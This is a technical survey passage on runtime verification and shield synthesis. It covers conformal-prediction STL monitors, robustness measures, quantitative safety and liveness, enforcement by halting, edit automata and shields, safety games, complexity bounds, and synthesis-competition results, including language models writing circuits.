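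In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) train a neural network on recorded runs to predict the next states from the states observed so far. They then compare the predicted robustness with the true robustness on a separate set of k calibration runs. Each run's score is the predicted value minus the true one, so a large score means that the prediction was too optimistic.

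Suppose the monitor may be too optimistic in at most a fraction δ of all runs. The researchers sort the k scores and take as their safety margin C the score at position

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 191st smallest score. If a new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 201, so it exceeds C with a probability of at most 5%. The monitor clears the run as safe if the predicted robustness is greater than C. This requires no assumption about the accuracy of the neural network. A poor network produces a large C, and the monitor then clears few runs.

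The guarantee limits the share of all runs that the monitor clears but that go on to violate the formula, not the share of cleared runs that fail. If the monitor clears only ten runs out of every 100, a limit of 5% still allows half of those ten to fail. The limit also applies to an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so a monitor calibrated on an unrepresentative set may exceed it.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the score stayed within C in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that the monitor cleared was safe. In a driving simulator, two neural-network controllers had to keep a car within 2.25 units of the lane's centre. With 200 calibration runs, the score stayed within C in 95 of 100 tests for each controller. The monitor cleared one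 car that later left the permitted area.

A second version of the method calculates an error limit for each predicted state rather than for the robustness, then finds the lowest robustness that any signal within those limits could have. This version can show which part of the formula is at risk of being violated, but it is more conservative and needs much more data. To keep the overall probability of an error below δ, the researchers divide δ by the number of predicted steps. For the aircraft's 200 steps, this allows each step an error probability of 0.025%, and the formula for p then gives a finite error limit only with at least 3,999 calibration runs. The 200 driving runs were far too few, so the researchers tested only the first version on the driving data.

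Both versions keep the same neural network when the specification changes, because the network predicts states, not whether a particular formula is true. Their main weakness is that they assume calibration runs and new runs come from the same source, so a controller calibrated in dry weather has no guarantee on ice. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) address such differences between calibration runs and new runs. Other work, including *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), uses a model of the system's dynamics to narrow the possible continuations, as the predictive semantics for LTL does.

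### Is the worst moment the right measure?

The minimum depends only on the worst sample. A car that drives at 9.6 for all four samples has a robustness of 0.4, the same as the car that reached 9.6 only at the end. This makes the minimum a poor way to compare how carefully two controllers drive.

A plain average would be worse, since margins of 3, 1, 1.5 and −0.5 average to a positive number even though the car broke the rule. Arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness avoids this problem. If all margins are positive, it adds 1 to each, takes their geometric mean and subtracts 1. Otherwise it counts the positive margins as zero and averages all of them. The first car scores about 1.3 and the car at a constant 9.6 scores 0.4. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) gives online intervals for both AGM and ordinary robustness in a related logic.

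Although the AGM score improves the comparison, it loses the guarantee about errors. An error of 0.5 in the last reading could hide a violation by the first car, even though the car's AGM score is 1.3. The minimum is the right measure of how much error the verdict can tolerate, because a single bad moment is enough to break the rule. A designer who wants to rank controllers needs a different measure, such as the AGM score, and can compute both from the same margins.

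Robustness can also depend on the choice of units when a formula combines different quantities. Suppose a car must drive at most 10 metres per second and stay at least 2 metres from obstacles, and its margins are 0.4 metres per second and 0.5 metres. The robustness of the conjunction is the smaller margin, 0.4, which comes from the speed. If the engineer measures speed in kilometres per hour instead, the speed margin becomes 1.44 and the robustness becomes 0.5, which comes from the distance, even though the car's behaviour has not changed.

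The choice of units never affects the sign of the robustness, so it doesn't change the verdict. To make the size meaningful, an engineer can divide each margin by the largest error expected in that quantity. A robustness above 1 then means that no combination of such errors can change the verdict. For example, if the speed may be wrong by 0.2 metres per second and the distance by 0.5 metres, margins of 0.4 metres per second and 0.5 metres become 2 and 1. The distance is therefore closer to violation relative to its possible error, whatever units the engineer uses.

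This remedy needs quantities with known errors, which camera-based systems often lack. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses predicates about embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an observation such as an image. A predicate can require the current embedding to lie within a distance ε of a reference, and its margin is ε minus the actual distance. These margins combine by the same minimum and maximum rules, but a margin of 0.1 has no obvious physical meaning.

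A signal can cross a threshold between two samples. Deshmukh and colleagues assume that each value stays constant until the next sample. If the car's speed is sampled at 8.5 and then at 9.6, a monitor that makes this assumption misses any peak above 10 in between.

A limit on how quickly the signal can change solves this problem. If the speed can change by at most r per second and the samples are d seconds apart, the true speed differs from the last sample by at most r·d. If the robustness is greater than r·d, the guarantee about errors means that the true signal also satisfies the specification. With a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and ten samples per second, r·d is 0.3, so the car's margin of 0.4 is enough. With one sample per second, r·d is 3, and the margin is too small to prove that the car kept to the speed limit. An engineer can use the same calculation to choose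 a sampling rate. For signals with no known limit on their rate of change, such as a vibration or an electrical spike, no sampling rate gives this guarantee.

### Quantitative safety and liveness

In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) show how much a finite prefix determines about the value of an infinite trace. Their answer covers any quantitative property, which they define as a function that assigns a value to each infinite trace, such as its robustness or a server's longest response time. The monitor's task is to reject false claims of the form "the value of this trace is at least v".

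A quantitative property is safe if each false claim that a trace's value is at least v is refuted by some finite prefix of that trace. Formally, if the value is not at least v, then after some prefix, the supremum of the values still possible is not at least v either. The property is co-safe if each false claim that the value is at most v is also refuted by some finite prefix. It is live if every trace whose value is below the maximum has some false "at least" claim that no prefix refutes. If the only values are 0 for false and 1 for true, these definitions reduce to the ordinary ones.

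Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the classes with a server's response times, measured in clock ticks:

| Property | What a prefix can refute | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest response time | "at least v", once a grant has come in fewer than v ticks | safe |
| Longest response time | "at most v", once a request has waited more than v ticks | co-safe |
| Average response time in the long run | nothing, since later responses can outweigh all earlier ones | live and co-live |

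Co-live means that the same holds for false "at most" claims. A monitor can report only a lower bound on the longest response time, and this bound rises over time.

The robustness of G (v ≤ 10) on an infinite run is a safe property. Its value is the infimum of all margins, so the smallest margin so far is an upper bound that approaches it. The lower end of the robustness interval never moves, because the car could always speed up later. For F (v ≥ 10), the two ends switch roles. A formula whose time intervals are all bounded is both safe and co-safe, since a finite part of the signal determines its value exactly.

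Henzinger and colleagues also extend Alpern and Schneider's decomposition. They prove that every quantitative property is the minimum of a safe property and a live one, taken separately for each trace. The until operator shows what this means for margins. Its robustness satisfies

ρ(φ U ψ) = min(ρ(φ W ψ), ρ(F ψ)),

which is the earlier equation p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q with numbers in place of truth values. For predicates φ and ψ, a monitor can bound the weak until from above ever more closely, while the margin of F ψ can always still rise.

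Numerical values, unlike truth values, can also be approximated. A property is α-safe if, for every claim that overstates a run's value by more than α, some finite prefix of the run refutes it, even if smaller overstatements are never detected. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if a property is α-safe and β-co-safe for some finite α and β, a monitor with finitely many states can approximate it as precisely as the user wants. For example, suppose a monitor computes a total cost in which each step counts half as much as the one before. If no step costs more than 1, all the steps after the tenth together add less than 0.002 to the total, so the monitor only has to distinguish the first ten.

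## How is a shield synthesized?

A shield must prevent violations itself, whereas a monitor only outputs a verdict or a margin and leaves the response to others. The properties a shield can enforce therefore depend on how it can change the system's behaviour, from stopping a program to replacing a single output.

### Halting, holding back and correcting

The simplest intervention is to stop the program. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that observe a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. In one example, a program must not send messages after reading a file. The automaton for this rule has two states, one for before the first file read and one for after it. The second state has no transition for sending, so the mechanism halts a program that tries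 to send a message after reading a file.

Schneider showed that halting a program can enforce only safety properties. The program may end by itself after any step, so the enforcement mechanism must never let through a prefix that breaks the rule, even if a later step would have repaired it. It must also reject every forbidden run after finitely many steps, so every violation has a bad prefix, as with violation-complete monitors. For example, once a customer has paid, a mechanism can stop a shop from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the shop deliver, because the shop may do nothing.

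However, halting a program cannot enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program halts. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting does enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

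In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied a more powerful mechanism, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. It can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then release them once they form a permitted sequence. In the shop example, it would hold back the payment until the delivery follows, then release both. Without a delivery, the payment would never take effect.

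This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite trace satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. Every safety property is a renewal property. The response rule G (r → F a) is also one if finite traces have their LTLf meaning, even though an LTL3 monitor never gives a verdict on it. An infinite trace satisfies this rule exactly when it has infinitely many points where no request is pending.

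The similar rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens is not a renewal property. A program could always open the next resource before closing the previous one. It would eventually close every resource, but some resource would always be open after the first step, so an edit automaton would hold back the program's actions forever.

Holding back actions also fails when an action has to reach the outside world before the program can continue. For example, a program cannot receive a reply to an email that the mechanism has suppressed. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, adds the practical objection that whoever writes an edit automaton must specify both the property and how to enforce it. He instead uses formulas of a branching-time logic to generate enforcers that suppress actions. He proves that these enforcers are sound, meaning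 the resulting behaviour always satisfies the formula, and transparent, meaning they do not interfere with correct behaviour.

Many controllers and digital circuits cannot halt or wait. A traffic light, for example, must show some combination of colours at every moment. For such systems, *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shield, a component that reads the system's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output within the same time step. It cannot add or remove steps, and it must choose the correction without knowing the next input.

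### From a specification to a set of allowed outputs

Synthesis starts from a safety automaton, a deterministic automaton that reads inputs and outputs and has a set of safe states. A trace satisfies the specification if its run visits only safe states. For a safety formula in LTL, the LTL3 monitor already has this form, with "false" as its only unsafe state. The automata for multiple rules combine into one product automaton.

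The automaton then defines a safety game. At each step the environment chooses the inputs, the system chooses the outputs, and the automaton moves to its next state. The system loses if the play ever reaches an unsafe state.

An algorithm computes the winning region by elimination:

1. Start with all safe states.
2. Remove every state in which some input leaves the system without an output that leads to a remaining state.
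3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

If δ(q, x, y) is the state that follows q after input x and output y, one round is

Wₙ₊₁ = {q ∈ Wₙ : for every x there is a y with δ(q, x, y) ∈ Wₙ}.

The algorithm finishes in at most as many rounds as the automaton has states. The final set W is a fixpoint, so another round would leave it unchanged. From any state in W, the system can answer every input with an output that keeps it in W, so it can stay safe forever. From a state that the algorithm removed in round n, the environment can force an unsafe state within n steps. If the algorithm removes the initial state, the specification is unrealizable and no shield can enforce it.

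The shield follows directly from W. In state q with input x, the allowed outputs are

{y : δ(q, x, y) ∈ W}.

Adding any other output to this set would make it unsafe, because the environment could force a violation after that output. In *Shield synthesis*, Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) give the set to a human operator, who may choose any action in it. Their case study is mission planning for unmanned aircraft, and they also want the shield to explain why it rules out an action.

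*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls this kind of shield a pre-shield. A post-shield checks an output after the system has chosen it and replaces it if necessary. The paper notes that both follow from the same strategy, which permits every output that stays in W. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces this construction to the original work on shields.

### A robot that must get back to its dock

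For example, a flying robot has b units of battery charge and is d metres from its dock. While away from the dock, it uses one unit per step to fly one metre further out, fly one metre back or hover. It can recharge at the dock. The battery must never be empty away from the dock, so a state (b, d) is unsafe if b = 0 and d ≥ 1.

As long as nothing disturbs the robot, the environment has no choices to make. The algorithm removes these states:

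| Round | States removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), ... | the battery is empty away from the dock |
| 1 | (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4), ... | one unit is enough for only one metre |
| 2 | (2, 3), (2, 4), (2, 5), ... | every move leads to a state removed in round 1 |
| 3 | (3, 4), (3, 5), (3, 6), ... | every move leads to a state removed in round 2 |

State (1, 1) remains because the robot can reach the dock with its last unit. In general, round n removes the states with b = n and d ≥ n + 1. If the battery holds ten units, round 10 is the last to remove any states, and the winning region consists of the states with b ≥ d.

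Flying further out leads from (b, d) to (b−1, d+1), so the shield allows it only if b − 1 ≥ d + 1. Suppose the robot leaves the dock with ten units and its controller always chooses to fly further out. At (5, 5), the shield forbids both flying further out and hovering, so the robot has to turn back.

Without the shield, the robot would fly on to (4, 6) and run out of power four steps later, at (0, 10). An LTL3 monitor would not report a violation before then. A predictive monitor with an exact model of the robot would report one at (4, 6), but the robot could no longer get home from there. The shield has to intervene one step earlier, while the robot still has a safe alternative.

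### Wind and the need for assumptions

Suppose a gust of wind can cancel a move, so the robot uses one unit but stays where it is. If gusts are unlimited, round 1 also removes (1, 1), because a gust can cancel the robot's last move home. Round 2 then removes (2, 1), and so on until no state away from the dock remains. The shield therefore never lets the robot leave its dock, which satisfies the rule but makes the robot useless.

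A useful shield needs an assumption about the wind. It isn't enough to assume that the gusts eventually stop, because the battery may be empty by then. Suppose instead that at most two gusts occur per flight. The game must then also keep track of g, the number of gusts that may still occur. Away from the dock, the winning region becomes

b ≥ d + g.

The robot has no information about a gust when it selects a move, so the shield allows the move only if the result is safe with and without a gust. If no gust has occurred on the way out, the robot must now turn back at (6, 4) instead of (5, 5). Protecting against two gusts reduces the robot's range by one metre.

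If a third gust occurs, the shield's guarantee no longer applies and the robot may not get home. A monitor can count the gusts and report that the assumption has failed.

### Choosing a correction

A post-shield must choose one of the allowed outputs, and a poor choice can force it to intervene again. Könighofer and colleagues show this with traffic lights for two roads. The two lights must never be green at once, and both must be red for at least one step between green on one road and green on the other. In the table, *gr* means green for the first road and red for the second.

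| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rr | gg | gr | gr | rr |
| Shield that changes gg to rg | rr | rg | rr | gr | rr |
| Shield that changes gg to rr | rr | rr | gr | gr | rr |

If the shield changes *gg* to *rg*, it must intervene again at step 3, because *gr* cannot directly follow *rg*. If it changes *gg* to *gr*, it doesn't need to intervene again here, but it would if the controller continued with *rg*. Only *rr* can be followed by either *gr* or *rg* without another correction.

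A shield that always showed red on both roads would satisfy both rules, but no car would ever cross. The controller's programmers also had goals that the shield's specification leaves out, such as keeping traffic moving. Könighofer and colleagues therefore require minimal deviation, which means that a shield may change an output only if it is wrong, that is, if the environment could force a violation after it. This requirement must hold for any controller, so the synthesis algorithm can treat the controller as a black box.

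### Limiting how long the shield deviates

When the system produces a wrong output, a k-stabilizing shield may deviate from the system for at most k consecutive steps, including the step with the wrong output. The shield that changes *gg* to *rr* is 1-stabilizing, while the one that changes it to *rg* needs two steps.

To synthesize such a shield, Bloem and colleagues add two automata to the specification. One tracks the states that the system could have reached with a correct output. If the first road has the green light and the controller outputs *gg*, the correct outputs would have been *gr* and *rr*, so this automaton keeps the states that either would have led to. Later outputs narrow the set, and only an output that is wrong in all remaining states counts as another violation. The other automaton records whether the shield's output differs from the system's.

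The product of these automata gives a larger safety game. The shield wins if its outputs always satisfy the specification and differ from the system's only during the k recovery steps. The synthesis tool starts with k = 1 and increases k until it finds a winning strategy or reaches a limit.

For some specifications, no k is large enough. Bloem and colleagues describe a system that must either output *a* forever or output *b* forever. If the system's first output is neither, the shield has to choose between them. If it chooses *a*, the system may output *b* from then on, and the shield must overrule it forever because of a single error.

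Increasing k step by step can never prove that no finite k works for a specification. Bloem and colleagues therefore describe a second construction, based on a Büchi game in which the shield must end its recovery phases infinitely often. Solving this game shows whether any finite k works.

Könighofer and colleagues use the same game to synthesize admissible shields, which exist whenever the specification is realizable. When the shield can guarantee recovery, it recovers in as few steps as possible. When it can't guarantee recovery, it chooses the correction that allows the fastest recovery if the system cooperates. In the example, it would choose *a* or *b* and stop deviating if the system then produced the same output. The shield enforces the specification whether or not the system cooperates.

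### Errors in quick succession

The 2015 method assumes that errors are rare. If a second violation occurs during recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the specification but no longer tries to follow the system. For a component that manages access to a shared resource, this could mean refusing every request from then on.

Wu, Zeng and Wang (2016), in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error*, give an example in which a circuit makes two errors in a row and then produces correct outputs again. The older shield remains in fail-safe mode and outputs 01 at every later step. Their shield resumes passing on the circuit's outputs immediately after the second error.

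Their method continues to track the possible correct states after every error. The shield must pass on the system's output unchanged whenever it is correct in at least one of those states. No shield can meet this condition for the rule that requires *a* forever or *b* forever. After the first error, both *a* and *b* count as correct, so the shield would have to pass on *b* even if it had just output *a*.

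Wu and colleagues found a shield for all 27 specifications in their test, while the older method could handle bursts of errors for only 13. For one specification with a time limit of 12 steps, the new shield had 27,338 states instead of 753, and synthesis took almost 24 minutes instead of six seconds. The new method was faster in other cases, such as the rule that p must occur within 512 steps, where it took 54 seconds instead of 509 and both shields had 515 states. The new method first solves two smaller games and uses their winning regions as the starting point for the large one.

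### Shield sizes and synthesis times

Bloem and colleagues tested their method on traffic lights, a bus arbiter and a set of common LTL patterns. They counted the latches, which store one bit each, and the two-input gates in each circuit.

The traffic lights stood where a highway crossed a farm road. A third rule required red on both roads whenever an emergency vehicle approached. That rule and the ban on two green lights concern only the current step, so a shield for only these two needed three gates and no latches. When the rule about changing from one green light to the other was added, the shield had 41 gates and five latches, and the tool produced it in a fraction of a second.

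The researchers then attached the shield to a controller with two deliberate bugs. One bug switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway if the last car left at a particular moment. The other left the farm road's light green when an emergency vehicle came. In the test run, the shield corrected each error at the step where it occurred and did not deviate from the controller's output afterwards.

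A bus arbiter decides which component of a chip may use a shared connection. One rule forbids a new transfer until the current burst of four transfers has finished. The shield for this rule had four latches and 77 gates, and it blocked a transfer that a miscounting arbiter started too early. Because a shield corrects a system's outputs but not its internal state, the arbiter's counter still ran as if the blocked transfer had started, and the next transfer could start only after the counter had run out.

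The researchers also combined more of the arbiter's rules:

| Rules combined | Automaton states | Output signals | Synthesis time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 65 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 242 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | no result after 3,600 |

The number of states alone does not predict the synthesis time, as the two combinations with 12 states show. Three of the nine combinations reached the time limit of one hour. Könighofer and colleagues later reported that none of the three has a k-stabilizing shield, and produced admissible shields for them in 45 to 432 seconds. But for one of them, rules 1, 2, 4 and 5, Wu and colleagues list a k-stabilizing shield that the older method found after 3,993 seconds. Unless the two groups encoded the rules differently, one of these results is wrong.

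The LTL patterns came from the survey by Dwyer and colleagues that Bauer and colleagues had used for their monitors. Bloem and colleagues took the first ten patterns and added time limits to those with a liveness part. For G ¬p, the shield needed no gates or latches, because it can hold p at false. For "p within 256 steps", the shield had 134 gates and 18 latches, and synthesis took 33 seconds.

The tenth pattern requires that p occur after q and before r, within a time limit. Its shields grew much faster:

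| Time limit in steps | Synthesis time in seconds | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.4 | 2,901 |
| 14 | 38 | 6,020 |
| 16 | 377 | 13,140 |

Könighofer and colleagues explain that, for some patterns, a single error leaves many possible states to track. The tracking automaton works with sets of states, so Bloem and colleagues' upper bound on synthesis time is exponential in the size of the specification's automaton. They do not consider this a serious problem in practice, because they expect a system's critical rules to be few and simple. The traffic-light rules support that view, but with the arbiter, even three or four rules can be too many for their tool.

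### Why a shield cannot wait for liveness to fail

Suppose the robot must eventually take a photograph, written as F photo. A shield with minimal deviation intervenes only when an output would make a violation unavoidable, but this rule has no bad prefixes. The shield therefore never has to act, and the robot may never take a photograph.

The game for this rule has the same problem because its safety automaton has no unsafe states. The algorithm therefore removes nothing, and the shield allows every output in every state. A Büchi game can add some protection by identifying moves after which the environment could prevent the photograph forever, such as flying into a tunnel whose door may close. Forbidding these moves keeps the photograph possible but doesn't make the robot take it.

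Edit automata can enforce some liveness properties because they can hold back a run's actions until the good event has happened. A reactive shield can't do this because it has to release an output at every step. Adding a deadline sets the latest step at which the shield can intervene. If a robot must take a photograph within 100 steps and hasn't done so after 99, the shield makes it take one at step 100.

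A shield can also break a liveness property that the system would otherwise satisfy. Könighofer and colleagues describe an arbiter that grants two resources infinitely often, but always both at once, while a safety rule allows only one grant per request. If the shield always keeps the grant for resource 2, nobody ever gets resource 1.

To prevent this, they add a condition to the game: if the system's own outputs satisfy the listed liveness properties, the corrected outputs must satisfy them too. The shield could then vary its corrections so that both resources get their turn. This method preserves liveness properties the system already has but does not enforce ones it lacks.

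*Follow the STARs* (2025) goes further, with a post-shield for learned controllers that covers all ω-regular objectives. These are the properties that Büchi automata can express, including liveness properties such as G F dock, which requires the robot to return to its dock infinitely often. To enforce such a property, a shield must sometimes send the robot back while it could still safely fly on, so the designer has to decide how soon the shield should intervene.

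## How hard is synthesis for realistic specifications?

The first shield-synthesis tool ran for an hour on four bus-arbiter rules without a result, yet most monitors for single rules from practice have only two to four states. Complexity theory explains part of this contrast. It describes how the worst-case time or memory for a task grows with the formula's length n. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in n, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. 2EXPTIME allows time 2^(2^p(n)), where p is a polynomial. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

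Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that deciding whether an LTL formula is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete. No algorithm can solve this problem in exponential time in the worst case, because 2EXPTIME provably contains problems that cannot be solved that fast. De Giacomo and Vardi showed in 2015 that LTLf synthesis is just as hard. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) cites synthesis's reputation for high complexity as one reason for its limited adoption in industry.

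| Task | Complexity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an LTL formula is a safety property | PSPACE-complete | Sistla, as cited by Kupferman and Vardi |
| Decide whether it is a liveness property, or monitorable | PSPACE-hard, and in EXPSPACE | arguments below |
| Build a deterministic monitor | at most 2^(2^O(n)) states, and for some formulas at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)) | Kupferman and Vardi |
| Solve a safety game | time linear in the number of transitions | argument below |
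| Decide LTL realizability | 2EXPTIME-complete | Pnueli and Rosner |
| Synthesize a system for an LTLf formula | 2EXPTIME-complete | De Giacomo and Vardi |
| Solve a GR(1) game | time polynomial in the number of states | argument below |

The test for safety takes the formula's Büchi automaton, removes every state that has no accepting run, and makes the remaining states accepting. The new automaton accepts exactly the traces whose every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy the formula. The formula is a safety property if none of these traces violates it. An algorithm can check this piece by piece, without storing the whole automaton.

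Deciding whether an LTL formula is a liveness property, or whether it is monitorable, is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, which is PSPACE-complete. F φ is a liveness property exactly when φ is satisfiable, because a trace that satisfies φ can follow any prefix. If p does not occur in φ, then F φ ∧ G F p is monitorable exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. Exponential memory is enough to decide both liveness and monitorability, because a search of the LTL3 monitor's states for a bad or an ugly prefix only needs to store a few states at a time.

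### Where the two exponentials come from

The first exponential comes from translating the formula into a Büchi automaton. Each state stands for a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy, and n subformulas have 2^n such sets. The second comes from making the automaton deterministic, which the monitor construction does by tracking sets of states.

Kupferman and Vardi prove that some safety formulas need both. In their example, a trace contains blocks of n bits and, at some point, a marker. The first marker must be immediately followed by a block that has not occurred before.

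A formula of length about n² can express this by requiring that some block match the block after the marker in its first bit, its second bit, and so on. The length is quadratic because referring to the i-th bit takes i next operators. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which block will be repeated and remember only that one, which takes about 2^n states.

A deterministic monitor cannot guess. If two prefixes contain different sets of blocks, some block w occurs in only one of them. When the marker and w follow, one run breaks the rule and the other does not, so the monitor must have been in different states before the marker. It therefore needs a state for every set of blocks:

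| Bits per block | Possible blocks | Sets of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

In general, there are 2^(2^n) sets. The formula's length grows with the square of n, so the lower bound contains a square root when expressed in terms of that length.

Even a nondeterministic automaton needs 2^(2^n) states to detect every bad prefix. Once all possible blocks have occurred, no new block is left, so the marker alone makes the prefix bad. To detect this, the automaton must verify that every block has occurred. Kupferman and Vardi's automata for informative prefixes are smaller, but they may raise an alarm late or not at all.

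A monitor that determinises during the run never has to build all these states. It needs about 32 bits to record which five-bit blocks have occurred, and about 128 kilobytes for 20-bit blocks.

### Why a shield costs more than a monitor

A shield cannot postpone the work in this way. Before it permits an output, it must rule out that the environment could later force a violation. That depends on states the run has not reached, so the game must be solved first.

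Given the automaton, the elimination algorithm can run in time linear in the number of transitions. It keeps a counter for each state and input, which records how many outputs still lead to a remaining state. When it removes a state, it lowers the counters of the transitions that lead there, and when a counter reaches zero, it removes that counter's state. It therefore handles each transition only once.

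But with ten input and ten output propositions, each state has 2^20 transitions, about a million. A monitor for the same rule follows one transition per snapshot and treats input and output propositions the same way.

A model of the environment enlarges the game further. For the flying robot with ten units of charge, distances from 0 to 10 give 121 combinations of charge and distance. Tracking whether zero, one or two gusts may still occur triples this to 363. A k-stabilizing shield multiplies the states again because it has to track how the system might have behaved correctly.

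The largest difference may be that a conjunction can be split among separate monitors but usually not among separate shields. If ten safety rules each have a ten-state automaton, ten separate monitors have 100 states in total. Every violation of the conjunction violates at least one rule, so at least one monitor will report it, although a conflict between rules may be detected late. For a shield, the product of the automata can have 10^10 states. Separate shields can make incompatible corrections. If one rule permits the outputs a and b and another permits b and c, the first shield may replace a wrong output with a and the second with c, and neither output satisfies both rules.

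### Results from the synthesis competition

SYNTCOMP, the annual reactive synthesis competition, shows how tools perform in practice. According to *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (2019), its first two editions covered only safety properties, given as monitor circuits. The people who wrote these circuits had already translated the properties from logic. The competition added a track for full LTL in 2016.

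In the 2025 competition, ltlsynt, which belongs to the Spot library, solved 1,297 of 1,586 LTL specifications, and SemML solved 1,295. The difference means little. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, report that some new specifications made SemML crash because of an error that was trivial to fix. They then ran a new version of their tool and three others on 1,585 specifications from the same set, with a limit of 30 minutes for each:

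| Tool | Realizability decided | Finite-state machine built | Circuit built |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

SemML's developers took these measurements themselves, but they used each competitor's best settings from its last competition and trained SemML's machine-learning component only on artificial formulas. All the tools solved 924 of the specifications in under ten seconds, and none solved 128. Only about 530 fall between these two groups, so the totals understate the differences between the tools.

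Synthesis tools often fail when a parameter of the specification becomes large. For example, one specification describes a detector that must signal when every client has finished at least once since the last signal. The competition uses ten sizes of this specification, the largest with 27 clients. Because the detector has to remember which clients have finished, a finite-state machine for the largest size needs about 2^27 (134 million) states, although a circuit needs only 27 bits of memory, one for each client. A short version of *Natural Synthesis* by Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) reports that the best algorithmic tools solved only 19 of 57 specifications from such parameterized families, each with one parameter value filled in.

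The same researchers asked language models to write the circuit directly in a hardware description language. A model checker tested each circuit and returned a counterexample if the circuit was wrong. For an unrealizable specification, the language model had to write a strategy for the environment instead. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 specifications without feedback and 1,467 after up to two counterexamples. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 1,193 to 1,355. The models solved 38 of the 57 parameterized specifications.

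*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) had reached a less favourable result for language models. On 434 specifications, ltlsynt solved 396 within ten minutes, including 143 that no language model solved. All the models together solved 258. *Natural Synthesis* lists GPT-5's result in that experiment as 229 out of 1,586, which greatly understates its success rate because the experiment covered only the 434. The later success in *Natural Synthesis* still seems real, since the models were newer and had larger reasoning budgets, and a model checker verifies every accepted circuit. However, the competition's specifications are public, so a model may have seen similar solutions in training, even though names and comments were removed from the specifications.

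The result is less useful for shields because a language model produces only one correct controller, which does not show which of the system's other outputs are also safe. A shield needs the winning region so that it can leave every safe output unchanged.

### Remedies and their price

Generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), restricts the form of the specification. Rules for single steps define what the environment and the system may do. Beyond these, the specification is one implication:

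(G F a₁ ∧ ... ∧ G F aₖ) → (G F g₁ ∧ ... ∧ G F gₘ).

If each assumption holds infinitely often, the system must reach each goal infinitely often. The solver computes three nested fixpoints. The innermost finds states where the system can keep some assumption false while it waits. The middle one adds states from which the system can get closer to the current goal. The outermost removes states from which the system cannot keep returning to all the goals. With N states, each fixpoint takes at most N rounds, so the total is at most about k·m·N³.

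This avoids the translation from general LTL, but N is still exponential in the number of propositions. The engineer also has to fit the specification into the form. For example, the response rule G (r → F g) needs an extra bit that becomes true at a request and false at a grant, and the goal becomes that this bit is false infinitely often. A conjunction of two implications does not generally fit the form. The form also does not stop the system from satisfying the implication by making an assumption fail. If the specification assumes that people pass through a door infinitely often, a robot could satisfy it by parking in the doorway and blocking them.

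Another restriction is to write safety rules in past-time LTL. A rule with k temporal operators needs k stored bits, so tracking it takes at most 2^k states in the game, which avoids the second exponential. But translating an existing formula into past-time LTL can bring the second exponential back. The rule about new blocks needs 2^(2^n) states in any deterministic monitor, so a past-time version needs at least 2^n temporal operators, or about a million for 20-bit blocks.

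Symbolic methods keep full LTL and represent sets of states as binary decision diagrams instead of lists. The size of these diagrams depends heavily on the order in which they test the variables. Křetínský and colleagues put the variables that simplify the formula most first, which was a key factor in solving an entire family of competition formulas. The diagrams are not guaranteed to save space, because, as Kupferman and Vardi note, a diagram for a doubly exponential automaton still needs exponentially many variables.

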